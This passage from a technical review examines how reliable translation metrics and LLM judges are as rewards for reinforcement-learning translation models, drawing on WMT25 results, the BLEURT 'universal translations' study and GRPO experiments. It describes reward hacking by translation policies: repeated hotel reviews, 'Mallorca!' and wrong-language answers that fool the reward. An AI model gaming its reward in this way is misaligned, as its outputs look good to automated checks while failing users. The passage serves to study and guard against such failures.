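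The original study included no translation metrics, so Gehrmann added CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with only 550 million parameters. The table compares its accuracy on the hard pairs with that of the two models that had done best on them.

| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
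| CometKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Gehrmann concludes that CometKiwi, the small metric, outperforms much larger models on text in languages other than English. That fits the English-to-Chinese results, but with 100 pairs a six-point lead could easily be chance, and Gureja and colleagues report 85% for both Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B. CometKiwi's 18-point deficit to GPT-4o on Chinese to English is less likely to be chance. Averaged over the four directions, CometKiwi scores 68% and GPT-4o 72%. These results, from models released in 2024 or earlier, support including a small metric among the candidates more than they support choosing it.

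Specialised metrics can also borrow from reward modelling. Most neural metrics learn by regression, which means predicting the raters' noisy absolute scores. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, trained a metric on pairs of translations instead, with the loss

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the metric's scores for the preferred and the rejected translation, *m* is the gap between their human ratings, and σ is the function 1 / (1 + e^−z) from the Bradley–Terry formula. The margin *m* makes the target gap between r⁺ and r⁻ wider where raters saw a bigger difference.

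With the same 0.5-billion-parameter base model as COMET-22, this raised accuracy on WMT 2022 from 82.8% to 85.8% for systems and from 54.5% to 55.4% for segments. The gain for segments, the level GRPO uses, is small, and the loss may not explain all of it because the two metrics also differ in their training data. A 9-billion-parameter version reached 60.2% on WMT 2024 segments, compared with 58.5% for MetricX-24.

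The loss in preference training depends only on differences between scores, so nothing stops the scores themselves from growing. In a 2-billion-parameter version without the margin, the average score climbed to about 17. Penalizing scores outside the range from −3 to 3 raised segment accuracy from 52.2% to 54.9% and system accuracy from 79.6% to 90.9%. A preference classifier's poor result may therefore reflect how its developers trained it rather than a weakness of preference data in general.

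In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2026) used preferences to train a metric that writes an analysis of accuracy, fluency and completeness before scoring a translation. With only 60,000 training pairs from two language pairs, it was competitive with leading metrics on the WMT data from 2022 to 2024.

### Results from the WMT shared tasks

The broadest recent test is the 2025 WMT task, which covered 16 language pairs with around 20 translation systems in each. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used two measures. Soft pairwise accuracy compares how a metric and human ratings rank pairs of systems, taking into account how certain each ranking is. The segment measure compares translations of the same passage and counts small differences in a metric's scores as ties, which is fairer to metrics with many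 decimal places than counting only identical scores as ties.

These are some of the averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

| Scorer | What it sees besides the translation | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
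| MetricX-25, QE version | Source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

The LLM judges were the best at ranking systems but did badly at scoring individual segments. Frequent ties may be part of the reason, since the segment measure can treat close scores as ties but cannot break existing ties. YiSi-1, which compares the meanings of words in the translation and the reference, and chrF, which only counts shared characters, had the best segment results. This surprised the organisers, because trained metrics had done better in recent years. They suggest that harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages may have contributed, but they are not sure of the explanation.

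The task includes Sentinel-cand to warn of weaknesses in the test. It scores translations without the source or a reference, so it cannot check whether they are accurate, yet it beat the 2022 CometKiwi on both measures and GPT-4.1 at the segment level. A metric can evidently do well on this test without checking meaning. A policy trained on a reward with the same weakness could become more fluent but less faithful to the source.

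Metric interference also affected the results. Some translation systems in the task had used metrics in training, so Lavie and colleagues repeated the system comparison with only the systems unlikely to have done so. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and the QE version of MetricX-25 from 0.681 to 0.747, while GPT-4.1 fell from 0.849 to 0.840. Sentinel-cand rose most, from 0.572 to 0.684. It ignores the source, so developers have little reason to train on it. But it shares a base model and a source of ratings with COMET, so its rise seems to reflect an error common to the metric family.

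The task changed too much in 2026 for that year's averages above 0.8 to show that metrics have improved since 2025. WMT expanded it to 21 language pairs and replaced references written from scratch with post-edited machine translations or synthetic references. According to *Hy-MT3*, the segment measure became Pairwise Difference Pearson, a correlation between differences in score, and the official results cover eight priority language directions.

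### Running the metric correctly

A faulty installation can invalidate the test. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored the same English–Chinese translations with the same COMET model under two versions of its software. The outdated version gave 0.911 and the current one gave 0.862. For English–German, the outdated version's score was too low, at 0.796 instead of 0.837. Installing COMET under an old version of Python gives the user the outdated software without warning.

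Reducing numerical precision can save computing time, but reducing it too far can make a metric rank systems incorrectly. Half precision ran up to twice as fast on a graphics processor and left the scores unchanged to three decimal places. With 8-bit precision, the English–German scores went up but the share of system pairs in the right order fell from 88.5% to 38.5%, so a developer who checked only the average score would have missed the problem.

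### What rated translations leave out

Rated test sets mostly contain translations by competent systems. If 1% of the translations are in the wrong language, they appear in only about 2% of the pairs, so a metric that misjudges all those pairs loses about two percentage points of accuracy. Yang and colleagues' classifier and their trained single-translation judge each later led a policy to write English in place of other languages, but only the judge had ranked poorly beforehand.

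Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET-22 Russian translations in place of Ukrainian ones, and it scored them 0.807, compared with 0.832 for the Ukrainian. Chinese text in place of Russian scored 0.536, more than the 0.463 for unrelated Russian sentences. CometKiwi receives only the source and the translation, so it has no information about which language the user requested. For German-to-English translation, it gave empty outputs an average score of 0.537, compared with 0.794 for a real system. In 8 of 550 cases, the real translation scored lower than an empty line. Sentences with their words shuffled scored only 0.307, so CometKiwi does penalise crude gibberish.

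Tan and Monz report results on ACES, a collection of translation errors in 146 language pairs. Metrics are scored from −1 to 1, and random guessing would score 0. CometKiwi scored −0.36 on wrong-language output, so it preferred the translation in the wrong language about two-thirds of the time. On the same errors, ReMedy's 9-billion-parameter version scored 0.31 with a reference and 0.04 without, and chrF scored 0.69. On text left in the source language, CometKiwi scored 0.23 and chrF scored 0.78.

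The 2025 WMT task included more of these failures than usual. Some systems wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic, or standard Arabic when it required Egyptian. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each scorer could identify catastrophic translations, defined as those with a human score below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged translations that were actually bad. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, CometKiwi 55% and chrF only 17%, despite chrF's good record on ACES. The LLM judge GEMBA-v2 reached 29%, although its score of 0.811 for ranking systems was among the best in the task. The researchers set each scorer's threshold for flagging a translation to maximize its F1, so these figures are best cases.

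A developer can easily add such cases to the ranking test by pairing good translations with empty lines, copied source text, unrelated sentences and correct translations into another language. Since a language identifier can catch wrong-language output more directly, Zouhar and colleagues recommend running one and giving any translation in the wrong language a score of zero. WMT also invites researchers to submit examples designed to make the metrics fail. All of these checks depend on somebody anticipating the failure, so they can miss unexpected errors that a policy learns during training.

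## Training with one quality metric and scoring with the others

Training a policy on one metric and scoring it with others can expose errors that nobody thought to test for, because the other scores often drop when those errors appear. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest early version of this experiment in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained a separate policy on each of six metrics, in six language directions, and tracked every metric throughout. Their models were far smaller than current ones, so the scores are out of date.

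### Six metrics as rewards

The researchers trained each policy first on reference translations and then with minimum risk training (MRT). For every source sentence, they took 12 candidate translations from a beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the most probable ones.

Besides BLEU, BLEURT and COMET, the study used BERTScore, BARTScore and UniTE. BERTScore compares a language model's internal representations of the words in the translation and the reference. BARTScore uses the probability that another language model, BART, assigns to the text. UniTE, like COMET, was trained on human ratings and builds on the language model XLM-RoBERTa. It can compare a translation with the reference alone or with both source and reference, and Yan and colleagues tried each form as a reward.

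The table shows the percentage change in each score for English to German, measured at the checkpoint where the reward was highest.

| Reward | Training steps | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE (reference only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | −100 | −177 | −80 | −574 | −397 |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | −100 | −107 | +15 | −435 | −423 |
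| COMET | 550 | −15 | −3 | +1.7 | +13 | +11 |
| UniTE (reference only) | 400 | −32 | −12 | −0.4 | +3 | +19 |
| UniTE (source and reference) | 600 | −39 | −15 | −2.4 | −4 | +22 |

A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative. Percentages in different columns aren't comparable, because each metric has its own zero point. BLEU started at 28.4, so the 15% fall after training on COMET is a loss of 4.2 points.

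The table leaves out BLEU as a reward because the policy trained on it never improved. Its best checkpoint was at step zero, and Yan and colleagues had already picked the starting model for its BLEU score. The result therefore doesn't show whether BLEU is safe to optimise.

In this direction, training on COMET raised the UniTE score and training on UniTE raised the COMET score, when UniTE saw only the reference. The two metrics share a base model, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics with the same base model tended to move together, so these gains are weak evidence of better translation. BLEURT has a different base model, which makes it a more independent check. After training on COMET, the BLEURT score rose in all six language directions, though never by more than 1.7%. After training on UniTE, it fell in four directions when UniTE saw only the reference and in five with the other form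 of UniTE. Yan and colleagues suggest that both COMET and UniTE may be more robust than the other metrics, but the BLEURT scores are stronger evidence for COMET than for UniTE.

### Universal translations

Yan and colleagues found that the output of the policy trained on BLEURT was often unrelated to the source. It had translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences into the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). Another 386 translations differed from this review only by a capital letter. On a scale of roughly 0 to 1, BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". The researchers call such sentences universal translations.

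Yan and colleagues trace the wording to the policy's training data, which contained many hotel reviews. MRT can reinforce a translation only if it appears among the candidates and BLEURT scores it highly. A policy trained on many hotel reviews is more likely to produce hotel-review text for an unrelated source. They suggest that BLEURT's training data, much of it synthetic, may have made the metric less likely to penalize such text, but they did not test this by retraining BLEURT.

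The hotel reviews in the training corpus probably explain the subject of the universal translation better than they explain its high BLEURT scores. The German-to-English policy did not collapse despite training on the same corpus, and the English-to-Chinese policy's BLEU score fell from 37.2 to 1.2 even though it trained on a different one.

BARTScore had a different kind of universal translation. In German-to-English translation, the most frequent outputs repeated "Mallorca!" BARTScore rewards text that a language model finds probable, and the researchers think this favours easily generated text such as repeated simple words. In a variant that measured how well the translation predicted the reference, they found universal suffixes, which a policy could add to a correct translation without lowering its score.

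BERTScore and BLEURT are both based on BERT, yet BERTScore fell sharply when the policy trained with BLEURT collapsed. One metric can therefore help reveal errors in another from the same family, and a fall on a related metric deserves more attention than a rise.

### Why BLEURT looked sound into English

Training on BLEURT raised COMET in all three directions into English and lowered it in all three out of English. The table orders the directions by the number of training steps before BLEURT peaked.

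| Direction | Steps | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% |
| English to German | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |

BLEU fell further with every increase in steps. BLEURT may score English more accurately, but the policies translating into English had also received far fewer updates when they reached their best scores. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show that BLEURT is safe as a reward for translation into English, since a different optimiser or a larger set of candidates might find high-scoring nonsense that this optimiser missed.

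The same problem affects the comparison of BLEURT with COMET. From English to German, COMET peaked at step 550 when used as the reward, and BLEURT at step 5,750. The early peak partly favours COMET, because MRT did not keep raising the score. But the table of rewards compares a policy after a short run with one trained for about ten times as long. Early in the BLEURT run, before the collapse, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE had all risen while BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. The COMET run showed the same pattern, and a developer who stopped the BLEURT run at that point would have had little reason to distrust BLEURT.

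### Two repairs

Yan and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the English-to-German collapse. The first mixes MRT with ordinary training on reference translations:

loss = λ · MRT loss + (1 − λ) · likelihood loss

The likelihood loss penalises the policy for giving low probability to the reference's words, so a policy that repeats a hotel review incurs a high loss. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the neural metrics trained on ratings rose and the other metrics stayed steady. Stopping the pure BLEURT run early gave larger gains on the neural metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

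The second repair combines two metrics into one reward. A sentence that fools BLEURT but not COMET then no longer earns the highest score. With BLEURT and COMET combined, COMET and UniTE both rose by about 14.5%, slightly more than after training on COMET alone. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore also raised COMET and UniTE and largely preserved the metrics not trained on ratings. The second combination has the stronger evidence behind it, because COMET was not part of its reward. (Metric averaging also works in decoding, where it needs no training.)

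To check for repeated sentences, the researchers measured the entropy of the outputs, which is higher when the outputs are spread over more distinct sentences. The policy trained on BLEURT alone scored 6.58 bits, equivalent to using about 96 sentences equally often. The policies trained on the two combined rewards each scored 11.55 bits, the same as the human references and the maximum for 3,003 sentences. These policies did not produce the universal translations, but entropy does not measure whether their translations were correct.

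Both repairs rely on automatic scores, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores would not reveal a defect common to all the metrics. Such a defect is the shared error in the earlier error model, and it means that a reward that raises the other metrics is not necessarily robust.

### BLEU and neural metrics under reinforcement learning

Training on a neural metric does not have to lower BLEU. In their 2024 experiments, Ramos and colleagues trained the language model T5 with BLEU, COMET and COMET-QE as rewards, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that GRPO simplifies. These are the English-to-German scores, along with those for a method without reward training that generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest COMET-QE score.

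| Method | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.45 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
| Training on BLEU | 35.55 | 86.8 | 45.0 | 76.1 |
| Training on COMET | 35.90 | 86.7 | 44.1 | 75.7 |
| Training on COMET-QE | 35.96 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |
| Selecting by COMET-QE | 31.46 | 87.1 | 53.8 | 75.9 |

Ramos and colleagues conclude that neural metrics make better rewards than BLEU, because training on them raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did. But the gap is only 0.4 points, and the policy trained on BLEU has the highest COMET score of the three. Normally the policy trained on a metric scores highest on it, but these three policies are so alike that the choice of reward hardly seems to have mattered, perhaps because none of them was optimized very hard.

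Selection raised COMET-QE by nearly 12 points instead of 3, and BLEU fell by 4. From English to French, COMET-QE rose even more, from 13.5 to 39.1, while BLEU fell by 5.6 points and BLEURT by 1.9. So selecting with COMET-QE lowered BLEU only when it changed the output a lot. The researchers had also used COMET-QE to filter the starting model's training data, which makes the metric's scores less independent.

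In a later study with newer models, *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024; published in a journal in 2026) compared BLEU with xCOMET, a neural metric that marks errors and rates their severity. A sentence-level reward gives the policy one score for the whole translation, while a token-level reward scores each token, so the policy can learn which words were wrong. For token-level rewards from xCOMET, the researchers gave 8 points to each token outside an error, 4 to one in a minor error, 2 in a major error and 1 in a critical error. For BLEU, they scored partial translations as the policy wrote them.

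These scores are for Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, on the 2024 WMT test from English to German.

| Reward | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET-22 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 45.14 | 63.30 | 69.18 | 72.18 | 88.90 |
| BLEU, sentence level | 46.07 | 63.77 | 70.01 | 72.26 | 89.20 |
| xCOMET, sentence level | 45.59 | 64.11 | 70.58 | 72.73 | 90.50 |
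| BLEU, token level | 46.13 | 64.15 | 70.11 | 72.22 | 89.22 |
| xCOMET, token level | 46.92 | 65.63 | 71.80 | 74.66 | 91.90 |

Training on token-level xCOMET gave the best scores on every metric, including BLEU. The sentence-level results are less consistent. When the older translation model NLLB trained on sentence-level xCOMET, its BLEURT score on the same test fell from 61.41 to 60.40 and its BLEU score barely changed. Training on sentence-level BLEU instead did at least as well on every metric except xCOMET.

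How the developer turns a metric's output into numbers can matter as much as the choice of metric. For English-to-French translation, training with sentence-level BLEU and xCOMET gave almost identical COMET-22 scores, 86.04 and 86.03. At token level, replacing the custom points with the standard MQM penalties lowered COMET-22 from 87.17 to 85.97.

In the French runs, chrF unexpectedly fell from 67.6 to 60.1 after token-level training on xCOMET, although BLEU rose by about one point. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the policy had focused on tokens at the expense of characters. But chrF was about 60 in every French run with this type of reward, whatever the points scheme, while BLEU ranged from 41.5 to 46.6. A difference in how the researchers calculated chrF would explain the low scores at least as well.

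Two professional translators rated 200 English-to-German translations from each of several NLLB policies, on a scale of 0 to 100. The automatic scores in the table are for the full test set.

| Training | BLEU | BLEURT | xCOMET | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.07 | 76.35 | 94.97 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| xCOMET, sentence level | 43.09 | 76.72 | 95.55 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
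| xCOMET, token level | 42.63 | 77.60 | 96.18 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| xCOMET, preference pairs | 42.30 | 76.70 | 95.31 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Human reference | – | – | – | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both raters preferred sentence-level and token-level training to fine-tuning alone. The token-level policy led on the neural metrics, but one rater scored the two policies about equally and the other preferred the sentence-level one. In a second evaluation, on Tower translations of texts of varying length, the token-level policy scored 82.6, 2.3 points more than the sentence-level one, and its lead was clearer on long texts. Nobody rated the policies trained on BLEU, so the claim that xCOMET is the better reward is based only on automatic metrics, several of them from the COMET family.

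### Preference pairs and the choice of candidates

The policy with the lowest human ratings had learned through contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). CPO starts from pairs of translations in which a metric has picked a winner, and minimises

−log σ(β · log(P(chosen) / P(rejected))) − log P(chosen)

where P is the policy's probability for a translation and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected translation, and the second is ordinary training on the chosen one. The metric ranks candidates beforehand and never scores what the policy writes during training.

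In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) used CPO on ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. The candidates for each sentence came from ALMA, GPT-4 and the human reference, and a metric chose the best and the worst. The table gives the average scores for translation out of English.

| Metric that picked the pairs | Candidates | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
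|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| xCOMET-QE | All three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| xCOMET-QE | No references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| xCOMET-QE | ALMA only, with tuned pairs | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |
| chrF | All three sources | 88.89 | 80.99 | 42.50 |
| chrF | No references | 90.83 | 79.37 | 51.11 |

In the second row the neural metrics rise and chrF falls. Most of the fall in chrF came from how the researchers built the pairs of chosen and rejected translations, rather than from the metric. When they removed the human references from the candidates, chrF rose instead, and more than half of the gain in xCOMET-QE remained. When they used only ALMA's own translations and tuned the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected ones, they got the highest xCOMET-QE score with a much smaller loss of chrF.

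The problem is clearer when the pairs are picked by chrF. A reference matches itself perfectly, so it was always the preferred translation. CPO on these pairs lowered every score, including chrF. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same references raised chrF slightly, to 50.30, so the damage came from the comparison with rejected translations. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that candidates from a single model are more alike, which limits such swings. Without references, training on chrF raised chrF, but both neural scores fell below the starting model's.

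The study has no human ratings, so we can't tell from it which of these policies translates best. It does show that a reward-by-metric table is a fair comparison of metrics only if the candidates and the training method suit all of them.

### Reference-free training in 13 languages

For many languages, developers have few reference translations to train on and less reason to trust the metrics. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) used GRPO to train NLLB models of 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters on about 1,000 English sentences per target language. The reward was the average of the CometKiwi and LaBSE scores. LaBSE measures how close the source and the translation are in meaning.

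The paper's main held-out metric was chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. chrF++ scores rose for all 13 target languages at both model sizes, although some gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The paper also used BERTScore and COMET-22. It calls COMET-22 independent in one place but elsewhere notes that COMET-22 shares a lineage with CometKiwi.

For four languages, one bilingual annotator compared up to 50 translations from the smaller model before and after training.

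| Target language | chrF++ | COMET-22 | BERTScore | Preferred trained model | Preferred starting model | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | +0.092 | +0.115 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | +0.004 | +0.006 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| Turkish | +0.91 | +0.001 | +0.002 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Polish | +0.41 | 0.000 | +0.001 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

The gain in Traditional Chinese was obvious to the annotator, partly because NLLB had an unusually visible fault to correct, as it often mixes Traditional and Simplified characters. For Bengali, three metrics of different types rose, but the annotator preferred the starting model slightly more often. With so few sentences, that preference could be chance. Still, agreement among held-out metrics did not guarantee an improvement that a reader could see.

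The larger model's Yoruba translations gained 0.12 on chrF++ and lost 0.006 on COMET-22, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues read as a sign of reward hacking. Both changes are tiny, but the fall on COMET-22 is notable because that metric is so closely related to the reward.

The worst failure was in Tibetan. Before training, the researchers tested the rewards on translations they had degraded in stages. CometKiwi's correlation with quality was only 0.12 for Tibetan, compared with at least 0.81 for the other 12 languages. A short training run still raised chrF++ by 3 points, but a run of 10,000 steps reduced it from 23.4 to below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnified trivial differences once the 12 sampled translations had nearly equal rewards. Keeping the best checkpoint avoided the collapse, and the researchers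 recommend making early stopping a required part of the method.

### What a fall in BLEU means

Researchers often attribute a lower BLEU score to freer wording, which is a plausible explanation. If the reference is "The contract expires at the end of March", the correct translation "The contract runs out at the end of March" scores about 51, while the incorrect "The contract expires at the end of May" scores 84. A policy that learns to paraphrase can therefore lose BLEU without becoming less accurate.

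Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, give this explanation for a model that can look things up before translating. They trained it on COMET and an LLM judge. From English to Chinese it scored 52.4 BLEU, compared with 55.4 for a system fine-tuned on references. Some gap is expected, because fine-tuning on references teaches a model to imitate their wording. But reward training still raised BLEU from the untrained model's 45.7. The evidence that the wording was both freer and better is weak, because COMET and the judge were part of the reward and the study's MQM scores came from an LLM instead of people.

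The 2021 BLEURT experiments by Shu and colleagues are a better test because they include both a real fall in BLEU and human judgements. Their policy trained on pairs made of the best and worst of ten candidates. From Japanese to English, BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8, and the policy changed about 12 tokens per sentence in texts that averaged 26 words. Raters compared about 50 sentences and found the new translation more accurate in 26% of cases and less accurate in 29%. The fall in BLEU without a clear change in accuracy fits the idea of freer wording. The ratings don't show an improvement, though, and a moderate loss might not show up in so few sentences.

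Across Japanese, German and Russian combined, raters judged the BLEURT policy more accurate than the starting model in 24% of cases and less accurate in 22%. They judged it more complete in 23% and less complete in 17%, a difference of about nine sentences that could easily be due to chance. The policy trained on a smoothed form of BLEU did better on accuracy, with raters judging it more accurate than the starting model in 26% of cases and less accurate in 16%. Raters mainly compared translations with the reference and didn't have to understand the source.

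Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. This supports the freer-wording explanation for individual sentences, but the researchers judged the translations themselves and chose only ones with large BLEURT gains. They also found that BLEURT could give very different scores to translations that differed only in a rare surname.

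In other cases, translations did get worse when BLEU fell. The universal translations are the extreme case, since their BLEU score of zero across 3,003 different sentences can't be explained by paraphrasing. The CPO policy is more instructive because none of its scores looked alarming. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, its BLEURT and xCOMET scores were slightly higher and its BLEU score was less than a point lower. Both raters still scored its translations lower, by 5 points and 1 point. The second difference is small, but both ratings fell along with BLEU while the neural metrics rose.

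The other metrics are therefore a better guide than the size of the fall in BLEU, unless BLEU approaches zero. In one study BLEU fell eight points with no clear loss of accuracy, while in another it fell less than one point and human ratings were lower. If BLEU falls and a neural metric from a different family rises, freer wording is a reasonable first guess. If only the reward's close relatives rise, as happened when UniTE was the reward for English to German, damage is more likely. However, a neural metric from a different family also rose early in the BLEURT run, so the developer also needs to train further and see whether the other neural metrics begin to fall.

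A more direct check is to score the policy's translations against additional references that translators have deliberately paraphrased. Most of the lost BLEU should come back if the translations are only worded more freely, but not if they drop or change part of the meaning.

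## Training with LLM judges and preference classifiers

LLM judges and preference classifiers can fail in ways that metrics do not, so they need their own training comparison. In 2026, Yang and colleagues took the rewards from their ranking test and trained copies of one model on BLEURT, CometKiwi, a preference classifier, a judge that scores one translation at a time, and a judge that ranks a whole group.

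### Five rewards for one model

The policy started from Qwen2.5-7B, as did the classifier and both judges. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on Chinese–English data with written reasoning, so that it worked through each text before translating. They then ran GRPO on about 150,000 examples in 10 languages, sampling four translations of each source. They evaluated the policies with BLEURT and an LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, giving the judge both the source and a human reference.

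These are the average scores for English into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese and Russian.

| Reward | BLEURT | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT | 66.6 | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi | 61.4 | 75.4 |
| Preference classifier | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Single-translation judge | 27.5 | 8.2 |
| Group judge | 64.7 | 83.9 |

BLEURT and the LLM judge both show that training on the single-translation judge ruined the policy and that training on the classifier brought no improvement. BLEURT gives the highest score to the policy trained on BLEURT, as expected. The LLM judge scores the group judge's policy 1.9 points higher than the BLEURT policy, but it is the same type of scorer as the group judge. By the LLM judge's scores, training on BLEURT achieved about 90% of the improvement that training on the group judge did. In the 2023 experiments with minimum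 risk training, optimising for BLEURT had made the model output hotel reviews, and the improvement here shows that such a collapse is not inevitable.

The classifier's result is the biggest problem for choosing rewards by ranking accuracy. The classifier had matched CometKiwi-XXL on human-rated translations and beaten it on the challenge set, yet the policy trained with it scored 10 points lower than the one trained with CometKiwi. Yang and colleagues used a smaller CometKiwi for training to save computing time, so the two tests don't compare exactly the same pair of rewards. The smaller model's ranking accuracy is unknown.

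The runs may also have differed in optimisation pressure. They largely reused the group judge's training settings, which omitted the KL penalty and did not divide advantages by their standard deviation. Without that division, a reward with widely spread scores pushes the policy harder than one with closely spaced scores. Yang and colleagues do not report how far each policy moved or any repeated runs with different seeds. The 1.9-point lead could therefore be chance, but the fall from 65.7 to 8.2 is too large for chance to explain.

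### Why the test languages matter

A developer who tested only translation from Chinese to English would have missed both failures.

| Reward | Chinese to English, BLEURT | Chinese to English, LLM judge | English to Chinese, BLEURT | English to Chinese, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.1 | 85.5 | 60.0 | 76.8 |
| BLEURT | 68.7 | 88.2 | 67.1 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi | 68.7 | 88.8 | 65.3 | 84.5 |
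| Preference classifier | 68.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 77.0 |
| Single-translation judge | 68.6 | 89.0 | 44.3 | 45.5 |
| Group judge | 67.4 | 89.9 | 64.8 | 87.9 |

On translation into English, the LLM judge ranked the two failing rewards second and third, and BLEURT ranked the group judge last. The policies trained on the failing rewards tended to answer in English regardless of the target language. Answering in English isn't an error when the target is English, so no metric could have detected this tendency from these translations.

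The failure is more likely due to the scarcity of wrong-language translations in the training data than to unfamiliar languages. The candidates came from a model already fine-tuned for multilingual translation, so the classifier and the single-translation judge had few examples from which to learn to penalize a fluent answer in the wrong language. Unfamiliar languages can't explain the whole failure, because both had been trained on Chinese–English data in both directions, and the policies trained with them still did badly from English to Chinese.

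The group judge was trained on the same Chinese–English data, yet it worked as a reward for seven other target languages. The policy's training languages also mattered. When Yang and colleagues used the group judge to train a policy on Chinese–English text alone, the policy averaged 79.2 on those seven languages instead of 83.9.

### Tied scores and wrong-language output

Yang and colleagues attribute part of the single-translation judge's failure to score saturation, in which many translations get the highest possible score. During training, this judge's rewards quickly rose almost to the maximum and stayed there, while the group judge's rewards rose more slowly and kept varying. Much larger models can have the same problem, as Gemini did in the ranking test.

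As described earlier, identical scores give GRPO no signal, so saturation alone would only stop the policy from improving. The policy gets worse only if the judge sometimes scores a bad translation above a good one. Suppose it gives three German translations 9 out of 10 and an English answer 10. The standard GRPO formula then gives each German translation an advantage of −0.58 and the English answer +1.73. Because the good translations are tied below the group's average, only the bad answer is positively reinforced.

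An English answer to an English source can be a copy or a close paraphrase, which preserves the meaning almost perfectly. A reward that ignores the target language can therefore score it above a real translation. BLEURT is better protected because it compares the output with a reference in the right language. The group judge's prompt names the target language, and an English answer is also easy to spot beside three German ones. (CometKiwi has no such protection, and QE rewards can produce the same failure.)

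The policy trained with the classifier averaged 64.9, which may reflect a mixture of good and useless translations. If answers in the wrong language scored zero and the others averaged 80, about one answer in five would be in the wrong language. The policy trained with the single-translation judge averaged 8.2, which implies that nearly all of its answers were wrong.

Yang and colleagues repeated most of the comparison with a different starting model, which they had fine-tuned on all the languages and which translated without reasoning first. For English into the seven languages, the LLM judge gave these scores:

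| Reward | From the Chinese–English starting model | From the multilingual starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 75.3 |
| BLEURT | 82.0 | 77.5 |
| Preference classifier | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| Single-translation judge | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Group judge | 83.9 | 78.9 |

This time the classifier did almost as well as the group judge, and slightly better from English to Chinese (85.4 against 85.2). This is plausibly because the multilingual model rarely answered in English to begin with, and GRPO can reinforce only what the policy produces. The new runs also used no reasoning and gave ten times as much weight to a stabilising term that adds ordinary likelihood training on the better samples. Whichever change mattered, the classifier's earlier failure was not due to the classifier alone. The single-translation judge failed from both starting points, which makes the case against it much stronger.

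### Coarse scales and literary style

A judge can also push a policy towards a style. Wang, Meng and Zhou, in *DeepTrans* (2026), trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate English literature into Chinese, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The judge scored the translation out of 100 and graded the policy's reasoning as 0, 1 or 2. The reward for a correctly formatted answer was

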